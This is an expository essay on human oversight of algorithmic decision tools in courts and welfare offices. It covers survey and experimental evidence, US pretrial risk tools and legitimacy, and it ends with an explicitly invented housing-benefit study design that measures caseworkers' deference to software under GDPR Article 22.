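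The percentages are the same, but the witness's evidence is about this particular bus, while the ownership figure is about buses in general. Participants expected both judges to convict more readily on the witness's word. They also expected the computer to convict more readily than the human with either kind of evidence. In one experiment, they rated a conviction by the computer at 5.30 on a seven-point scale and one by the human at 4.61.

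The fifth experiment replaced the bus with a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital, so the judge had to punish or reward the company. Participants expected the computer to act more readily than the human in both cases, but the gap was larger for punishment (0.88 points) than for reward (0.50). They also expected the human judge to give the witness more weight and the computer to treat both kinds of evidence alike. The sixth experiment replicated this difference in how the judges weighed evidence, but it disappeared when the researchers told the story with cartoon pictures, as they had in the first four experiments.

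Eric Loomis made a similar complaint about COMPAS, objecting that its scores described groups rather than him. These experiments suggest that many people expect machines to ignore that distinction, but they don't show that machines do ignore it. A result that depends on whether the story has pictures also may not carry over to a courtroom.

### Why American states adopted pretrial tools

The FATAL4JUSTICE? team planned an inventory of American systems. The closest published result is *The liberal dream of smart detention?* (Wenzelburger and König, 2022), which covers all 50 states over two decades but includes only statewide risk assessment instruments for pretrial decisions. Wenzelburger and König chose the pretrial stage partly because it had the best data. Their study leaves out tools that only individual counties use, and tools for sentencing and parole.

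In the data for *Making Sense of the Rise of Algorithm-Based Pre-trial Risk Assessment* (Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann, 2025), Virginia was the first state to adopt a pre-trial risk assessment tool, in 2003, and Rhode Island was among the last, in 2018. Many scholars have described this movement as bipartisan. Under the slogan "smart on crime", conservatives hoped to save money on prisons and liberals hoped to lock up fewer people. Supporters called the tools "the new silver bullet of criminal justice reform" (quoted in the same paper).

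Wenzelburger and König found that states were more likely to adopt a tool when Democrats controlled both the governorship and the legislature. Adoption was also associated with large prison populations, high public debt and the spread of the tools from state to state. None of these factors concerns how well a tool predicts. The findings are associations among 50 states, and states that elect Democrats differ in many other ways.

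How well a tool predicts also seems to matter little when states abandon it. In *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, König and Wenzelburger (2021) examined three states that had stopped or heavily restricted pretrial tools. Iowa and Idaho halted their introduction, and Alaska repealed its law on statewide use. König and Wenzelburger concluded that these decisions had less to do with the tools' technical properties and performance than with the tools becoming a political issue.

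Opponents of a tool have a political advantage because lawmakers, like judges, face lopsided blame. Rivals can blame them for a serious crime by a defendant whom the tool rated as low risk, but few people notice when the tool keeps a harmless defendant out of jail. Lawmakers could therefore reject a tool even if it reduced both kinds of mistake. But all three cases ended with a tool being stopped or restricted, so they can't show how often tools stay in use after a controversy.

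### Where legitimacy comes from

Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy for a public decision: whether the people it affects had a say (input), whether officials followed an acceptable process (throughput), and whether the results are good (output). *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) identifies threats that algorithms pose to all three. The burglary survey also covered all three, with involvement as input, transparency as throughput and correct predictions as output. Its respondents gave output the most weight.

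In *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* (2021), König and Wenzelburger argue that a public body can obtain the outcomes it wants by adjusting a system's parameters in advance, so the traditional justification for administrative decisions is no longer enough. This account of their argument comes from Prien's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*.

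In a benefits office, for example, parliament makes the rule, an officer establishes the facts, and the decision follows from the two. If the office buys a scoring system, somebody can set the cutoff so that 5,000 applicants face an extra check instead of 8,000. That choice resembles a rule made by parliament, but a manager or an engineer may make it. A more transparent system would let people see the cutoff, but would not give the manager or engineer the authority to set it. König and Wenzelburger therefore want stakeholders to help decide whether to adopt a system and how to design it. They say this requires critical civic groups, journalists, and a public that understands algorithms.

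The Germans in the conjoint study valued involvement even less than transparency. This suggests that governments will feel little public pressure to close the gap, though it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns who is entitled to decide. The pressure may be greater where the choices are openly political. König and colleagues cite research showing that, for decisions at the highest level of politics, citizens care little about an algorithm's performance and want either strong accountability or no algorithm. König and Wenzelburger argue that algorithms are no quick fix for the messiness of democratic politics, although supporters of a robot candidate for mayor in the Japanese city of Tama hoped a machine would be free of politicians' stubbornness and personal flaws.

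### What public approval can settle

Stated acceptance may not predict what people do. König and colleagues concede that citizens do not choose between algorithms in daily life, and many respondents barely read the introduction. There is some evidence that such surveys can work, as Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) found that answers to a similar survey came close to how Swiss citizens had voted on real citizenship applications. But those voters had decided such cases before, whereas hardly anyone has voted on police software. The German and American respondents also answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their views may not carry over to chatbots in courts or public offices.

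Most of the respondents had also never been subject to such a system. Research on procedural justice suggests that people insist on fair procedures especially when a decision goes against them, and the conjoint study presented no decision about any individual. A man whom the police have searched three times because of a faulty prediction might value independent testing at far more than 4.5 burglaries.

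Averages can also hide his view. Suppose a tenth of the population lives in areas the software flags, and all of them reject it completely, with a score of 0. If everybody else averages 0.69, the national average is 0.62, the figure in the German survey. The survey doesn't show that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. Even if those residents agreed with the majority, that would not make the use lawful. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals however popular a system is, and a search without legal grounds remains unlawful even if most voters approve of it.

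Defenders of surveys can reply that legitimacy depends partly on what people accept. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research in which people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to see the authority as legitimate and to obey the law. They add that a democracy should respond to its citizens' views on procedure. A court that most defendants consider unfair has a legitimacy problem even if its decisions are accurate, and researchers can discover this only by asking people.

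This reply justifies giving some weight to acceptance, above all among the people whom a system judges. But acceptance is not enough, because a government can win it without improving anything. Weak transparency increased respondents' support as much as strong transparency did. Respondents also hardly distinguished good performance from bad, and were more supportive when they already trusted the institution. People could therefore accept an unjust system because they trust the police force that runs it.

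## How to design a study that all four disciplines can use

A benefits office that wants to know whether it uses a system properly needs legal, ethical, behavioural and technical evidence about the same system and the same staff. Most of the research described so far provides only one kind of evidence, often about people who will never use the system. Two studies have combined several disciplines, and their gaps help show what a fuller design needs.

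### The Wisconsin warnings in an experiment

The Wisconsin Supreme Court assumed that written warnings would make judges treat COMPAS scores with care. Christoph Engel, a lawyer, and Nina Grgić-Hlača, a computer scientist, tested that assumption in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021). They tested 878 Americans with jury experience on fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

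According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language, added that the machine's accuracy was low, or included more cases of violent crime. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction without first deciding alone.

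Feedback on each case and payment for right answers had a small, uncertain effect. Participants clearly followed the advice less only when the researchers also added strong graphical warnings. They did so mainly when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings produced under-reliance.

The court's judgment provided the wording to test and the reason for testing it. Computer science provided predictions for cases with known outcomes, and psychology provided the method of asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. The design did not draw on ethics, although somebody has to decide whether a court may rely on a safeguard that changes no decisions.

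The result fits other research on courtrooms. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, cites a study in which experts who stated the limits of their findings carried about as much weight as those who did not. Vicente and Matute had more success with warnings in a medical setting, perhaps because their participants could check the advice.

The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas the court had set its conditions for sentencing. The evidence is against the warnings as a way to improve decisions, but a lawyer could also defend them as a way for a defendant to see the score's weaknesses in his own file and argue about them. The experiment doesn't test that purpose, for which the warnings' effect on the decision-maker matters less.

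### Hiring and lending with two kinds of advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study of whether human oversight prevents discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first created applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

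The researchers then trained two kinds of model on these data to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The generic models seemed more accurate (about 91% against 85%), but the team did not test either kind on new data, so both figures are probably too high.

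Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The researchers randomly gave 460 of them no advice, 474 the fair model's advice and 477 the generic model's. They told participants who got advice which model it came from, and warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they had chosen performed well.

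They followed the two models equally often, which was not very often. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Yet the advice still changed who was chosen:

| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
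| Fair model | No clear preference | Fair advice did not reduce the bias |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit responsible for the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion, but gives less support to the 2024 paper's claim that participants overrode the fair model to favour the applicants they preferred. The preferences participants had stated beforehand influenced their choices just as much without any advice as with the fair model's advice.

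Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment followed, then workshops with 14 researchers on fair AI and eight Commission policymakers. The European Commission calls this a sequential explanatory design, in which the interviews come second and help to explain the numbers. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An experiment without employers could not have produced the finding about employers' guidelines, though these 13 volunteers may not be typical.

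Here the question came from the law, because both the GDPR and the AI Act rely on people to catch discrimination. Behavioural researchers designed the paid tasks, and computer scientists built the models. The researchers discussed what fairness means only after collecting the data. Nobody had agreed beforehand how large a gap between men and women would count as unlawful, or what the Commission would do if such a gap appeared. A lawyer reading the results therefore still has to decide whether they show a breach.

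### Which human, and what for

Researchers from different fields also need to mean the same thing by "oversight". In 2025 a group met at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, to work on this. Gaube and colleagues, a team of twenty from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, published the resulting framework.

They divide the situation into two layers. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules of the workplace. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and can intervene, along with their own tools, time and instructions. In one of their examples, a radiologist in the task layer uses software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the software is getting worse.

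"The human in the loop" can therefore refer to people with different jobs. A study that finds caseworkers deferring to software doesn't show that their office lacks oversight, because a team leader may catch the mistakes later. Similarly, a good auditor may not protect people whose claims she never samples. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between overseeing single outputs as they appear, overseeing the system's pattern of outputs over weeks, and overseeing legal compliance. These tasks often need different people, because no caseworker can see a pattern across 5,000 files.

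The framework names three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last, and each needs its own test:

| Demand | What people must do | A test in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the system fails or reaches its limits | Switch the software off and see how well staff decide |
| Error detection | Notice inadequate output and decide whether to override it | Add files with known mistakes to the queue |
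| Synergy | Override wrong output and accept right output, until the two together beat either alone | Compare staff with the software, staff alone and the software alone |

An office that passes one test may still fail another. For example, staff who do well with the software may be unable to do their work when it breaks down.

### Four effects of a tool that people get used to

Both combined studies lasted a single session, but office workers use software for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 (18.6%) addressed how people change as they use a tool. They argue that "the effect of the tool" is too vague a target for a trial, and they define four estimands, the exact quantities a study sets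 out to estimate.

Yₜ(past, now) is the average outcome at decision number t, where "past" and "now" are each 1 with the tool and 0 without it. Yₜ(1, 0) is the average outcome for people who have always had the tool and have just lost it.

| Effect | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global | τₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | What changes if everybody always has the tool? |
| Immediate | δₜ = Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0) | What happens the first time somebody uses it? |
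| Habituation | Δₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1) | What does getting used to it add or take away? |
| Skilling | λₜ = Yₜ(1, 0) − Yₜ(0, 0) | How do people decide after losing it, compared with people who never had it? |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose doctors who have never had a tool diagnose 70 out of 100 cases correctly. Doctors using it for the first time get 78 right, doctors who have used it for months get 74, and doctors who have just lost it get 66. The immediate effect is +8, the habituation effect −4, and the global effect +4. The skilling effect is −4, so the doctors have become worse at working alone. Reporting only the global effect would hide the loss of half the initial benefit, which further training might restore.

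To observe all four situations at once, the researcher has to stagger when people gain and lose the tool. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge. With four months, it takes eight groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in month 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in month 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
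| Starts in month 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Stops in month 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Stops in month 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
| Stops in month 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

In month 3, the "always" and "stops in month 4" groups have had the tool throughout. The "starts in month 3" group is using it for the first time, and the "stops in month 3" group has just lost it. The "never" and "starts in month 4" groups have not had it. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the differences between these sets of people estimate the four effects.

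Many trials instead randomise each case, as the Dane County trial did. Wang and Baiocchi calculate how misleading this can be. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and long use makes people agree with it in 20 more cases out of 100, whether or not it is right. The tool is right in 16 of those cases and wrong in four, so people gain a net 12 right answers. In their model, someone who sees the tool in only half of her cases acquires only half of the habit, so the trial finds a gain of six from habit when full adoption would produce 12. If people instead grow tired of a tool's mistakes and start ignoring it, this kind of trial overstates its benefit.

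In this example, automation bias improves average accuracy because the tool is usually right. But it harms the four people whose cases the tool got wrong, and a study that measures only total accuracy will not show that harm.

The staggered design estimates the global effect less precisely, because only four of the eight groups help to estimate it in month 3. In a simulation of growing automation bias, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate that effect better than randomising cases alone, even when habit had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when habit had a weak influence. A small office is therefore better off with two fixed groups, although it then can't separate the four effects. The staggered design also assumes that the software stays the same and that colleagues don't influence each other, so it doesn't suit a chatbot that adapts to each user.

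### A legal test becomes a number

The following invented study combines these parts. A national agency with 224 caseworkers plans to introduce software that recommends approving or refusing housing benefit. It wants to know whether the caseworkers will still be making the decisions.

The lawyers begin, because their question determines what the others measure. They ask whether staff would "draw strongly" on the recommendation, which could make it an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The team turns this into a causal question: of every 100 claims the software would refuse, how many more do caseworkers refuse when they see its recommendation than when they don't? The lawyers propose counting 20 or more as "strongly". No court has set a figure, and another lawyer might choose ten. But anyone can apply a different threshold to the same result, which wouldn't be possible if the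 study had measured something else, such as how much staff say they trust the software.

The team then agrees on which errors matter and to whom. An applicant who is wrongly refused may lose her home, while a wrong approval costs the agency money, which it may later demand back from the applicant. Ethicists and representatives of applicants have to weigh these harms, and ask who will bear them, before anybody knows which kind the software increases. A good average would not justify a rise in wrong refusals that affects only applicants who need an interpreter, so the team plans a separate analysis for this group.

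### Hidden recommendations and planted mistakes

The software runs on every claim from the first day and records its recommendations, but half of the caseworkers don't see them. Researchers need these records to measure how often caseworkers' decisions differ from recommendations they haven't seen. The Polish, Spanish and Catalan figures lack this baseline.

Computer scientists next test the software on old claims and collect its real mistakes, which are a better test than invented ones because staff will face mistakes like these. Three experienced officials decide each claim separately, and the team keeps only those on which all three agree. It changes the names and details and puts the files in the normal queue. Files with an agreed answer also avoid the selective labels problem, which arises because outcomes for real applicants, like those for defendants in jail, depend on what was decided.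 Nobody is waiting for a decision on these files, so a caseworker who accepts a mistake harms no one.

Each caseworker receives 40 such files in the fourth month. The software recommends refusal in all of them, wrongly in 20 and rightly in 20. The test files should be a small part of the month's work, because staff who constantly see mistakes will become more suspicious than usual. The agency tells staff and their representatives that test files exist, without identifying them, and promises in writing not to use the results to assess anybody. The files still raise an ethical problem because, at 15 minutes each, they take up 2,240 hours in which real applicants wait longer.

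### Who gets the software, and when

In the first three months, 112 caseworkers chosen at random have the software. In month 4, half of them lose it, and half of the other 112 get it for the first time. This is the smallest version of Wang and Baiocchi's design, with two stages and four groups of 56. The invented results below show how often caseworkers approved the 20 claims that the software wrongly recommended refusing. Each column is one possible outcome of the study.

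| Caseworkers | They follow the screen | They have learned to decide like the software |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% | 60% |
| Received it in month 4 | 50% | 60% |
| Had it throughout | 50% | 50% |
| Lost it in month 4 | 60% | 50% |

The global effect is a loss of ten percentage points in both columns. In the column on following the screen, the whole loss appears immediately and disappears when the software is removed, which is the pattern expected from deference. In the other column, first-time users do as well as before, but people keep making the software's mistakes after it is removed. They may have been steered, or they may have lost practice. The 20 files with right recommendations help to tell these apart, because someone steered towards refusal will get more of them right, while someone who has become careless will get more of them wrong.

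If the agency had started the study after everybody had used the software for a year, it could only have taken the software away from some people and compared them with the rest. The column on learning shows 50% for both groups in that comparison, so the agency would have concluded that the software had no influence.

Caseworkers also talk to each other, so someone without the software may be influenced by a colleague who has it. Assigning whole offices to the four groups would reduce this problem but would require more caseworkers to reach the same precision.

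### How many caseworkers

Suppose the agency wants to detect a difference between overriding 50% and 60% of wrong recommendations. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If all decisions were independent, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 decisions.

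If each caseworker makes 20 decisions, that would be 20 caseworkers per group. But decisions by the same person resemble each other, because some people check everything and others hardly anything. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation that lies between people. If it is 0.1, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,115 decisions, or 56 caseworkers, and four groups need 224.

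Giving each caseworker more files helps little. Doubling the number of wrong recommendations each one sees to 40 raises the multiplier to 4.9, and each group still needs 48 caseworkers, only eight fewer than before. An experiment with a handful of officials and thousands of files can therefore look large but contain little information about officials in general.

### One result, several readings

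Suppose the global effect is the loss of ten points in the table, and that on the files with right recommendations, the caseworkers who had the software throughout refused 82% of claims and those who never had it 70%. These figures can't be averaged as they stand, because half of the planted recommendations were wrong. The computer scientists know from their tests that in real use about one recommended refusal in ten is wrong. Applied to 1,000 recommended refusals, the results are:

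| | Never had the software | Had it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals (100 eligible applicants) | 40 | 50 |
| Right refusals (900 ineligible applicants) | 630 | 738 |
| All refusals | 670 | 788 |

The lawyers need to know whether the software adds more refusals than the agreed limit of 20 in 100. It adds an estimated 118 per 1,000, or about 12 in 100, with a margin of error of about six either way. The true figure is probably between 6 and 18, which is below the limit. If the estimate had been 17, the range would have included 20 and the legal question would have stayed open. A study may therefore need a larger sample to show whether an influence exceeds a legal limit than to detect the influence.

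The software produces ten more wrong refusals and prevents 108 wrong approvals. The ethicists would count that as an improvement unless a wrong refusal is more than about eleven times as bad as a wrong approval, which is why they had to discuss the weights first. Caseworkers with the software missed 50 of the 100 mistakes, but those without it wrongly refused 40 of the same applicants, so psychologists can attribute only ten of the 50 to deference or steering. A course on automation bias would not prevent most of these errors, and the agency should find out why these files are so hard.

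### Interviews and a promise made in advance

The team then interviews caseworkers, as in the Commission's study, but selects them by their results instead of relying on volunteers. It invites some who caught most of the planted mistakes and some who caught few, and goes through their own files with them. The questions follow the four conditions for effective oversight, from whether the caseworkers could have changed the result to whether they thought it was their job. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend such interviews, because the four effects don't show why people changed.

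Workshops can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many began by checking every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system graded, and contact with other overseers. The groups were small and worked under an extreme time limit, but the results suggest asking the caseworkers how they decide which files to read closely.

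Before the study starts, the agency publishes what each result will lead to:

| Result | What the agency will do |
|---|---|
| The software adds at least 20 refusals per 100 recommended | Treat its recommendations as automated decisions under Article 22 |
| The range includes 20 | Do the same until a larger study settles the question |
| Staff override fewer than 80% of wrong refusals | Stop describing staff review as a safeguard for applicants |
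| Wrong refusals rise among applicants who need an interpreter | Withdraw the software for their claims, whatever the average |
| Staff who lose the software do worse than staff who never had it | Have every caseworker decide some claims each month without it |

In the invented results, staff override only 50% of wrong refusals, so the agency has to give up its claim about staff review even though it passes the legal test. Without the published table, it could have reported only the legal result. Lawyers and ethicists also commit to which results would change their minds. If an ethicist says that no result would change hers, her premise is moral rather than factual, and the team can record it and spend its money on other questions.

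Engel warns that an authority may lose interest and end a trial before it has produced enough data. The agreement should therefore also cover how long the study runs and who may publish it if it stops early.

### Words that differ, and words that change the answers

Members of a mixed team can agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. Article 22 covers decisions with "similarly significant" effects, by which lawyers mean effects that are serious for the person. To a statistician, a significant effect is one unlikely to be due to chance, and it may be tiny. In the SCHUFA judgment a credit score counted as a "decision", while in Wang and Baiocchi's notation the human always makes the decision and the algorithm only recommends. "Bias" can mean a judge's partiality, a habit of thought, or an estimate that is wrong on average. The team can avoid this confusion by writing down, next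 to each important word, what it will count. For example, it could define "staff defer" as "staff refuse a claim that they would have approved without the recommendation".

The words that participants read need the same care. A 2022 study by Grgić-Hlača, Markus Langer and others described the same systems to lay people as an algorithm, as AI or as a computer program. The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Two surveys can therefore get different results because one used "AI" and the other "software". The caseworker study should use the name that appears on the agency's screens. If the agency hasn't chosen one, the team could randomise the term, though this would require more groups.

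### Cases without an agreed answer

The planted files work because three officials agree on the answer. Many legal cases have no such agreed answer. Engel describes the typical courtroom task as severely ambiguous, because several chains of events may explain the same evidence. As judges build a coherent story, they reinterpret the evidence to fit it.

The invented study leaves such cases out, so it covers only clear ones, and a recommendation may have most influence where the file is unclear. The team can still study unclear files without calling any decision right or wrong, by measuring how often the recommendation changes the outcome and whether caseworkers who see it agree with each other more. Greater agreement means that similar applicants are treated more equally, though it is no improvement if everybody agrees on a bad rule. The team can also change a detail that the law treats as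 irrelevant, such as the applicant's first name, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that is an error on any view of the right outcome. Engel cites experiments with complete fictitious cases in which clearly irrelevant characteristics of the defendant strongly influenced judges.

A panel's verdict is a reasonable substitute for the truth in some cases. Engel cites experiments in which groups made fewer errors than individual judges, even when they only counted votes. But the officials on the panel share the agency's habits, and a tribunal might disagree with all three. Adding a lawyer who represents applicants would make unanimous verdicts rarer and more convincing.

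Studies in real courts are also difficult because judges may not be willing or allowed to treat similar parties differently for research. Engel notes that in the worst case researchers can't have a true control group and can only compare two versions of an intervention. For example, a court could compare showing judges a score before they read the file with showing it afterwards. This would establish which is better, but not whether judges should see the score at all.

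### From the average to one applicant

A refused applicant wants to know whether the software caused her refusal, but the study can give her only a probability. If a recommendation to refuse never makes a caseworker approve a claim, the software caused 118 of the 788 refusals made under it, or about 15%. If she can show that she was eligible, the figure is 10 of 50 refusals, or 20%. Neither figure meets the civil standard of proof, so a court would reject her lawsuit and, for the same reason, the lawsuits of all 118 people whose refusals the software caused.

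The average is, however, good evidence of how much the agency's procedure relies on the software. Regulators and courts that review a whole practice can use it and can order a remedy for the group. For example, reopening all 788 refusals would find the 50 eligible applicants, including the 40 whom the agency would have refused even without the software.

If caseworkers recorded a provisional decision in the file before seeing the recommendation, that record would help some applicants. But where staff have learned to decide like the software, as in one column of the table, only a comparison with colleagues who never had the software would reveal its influence.
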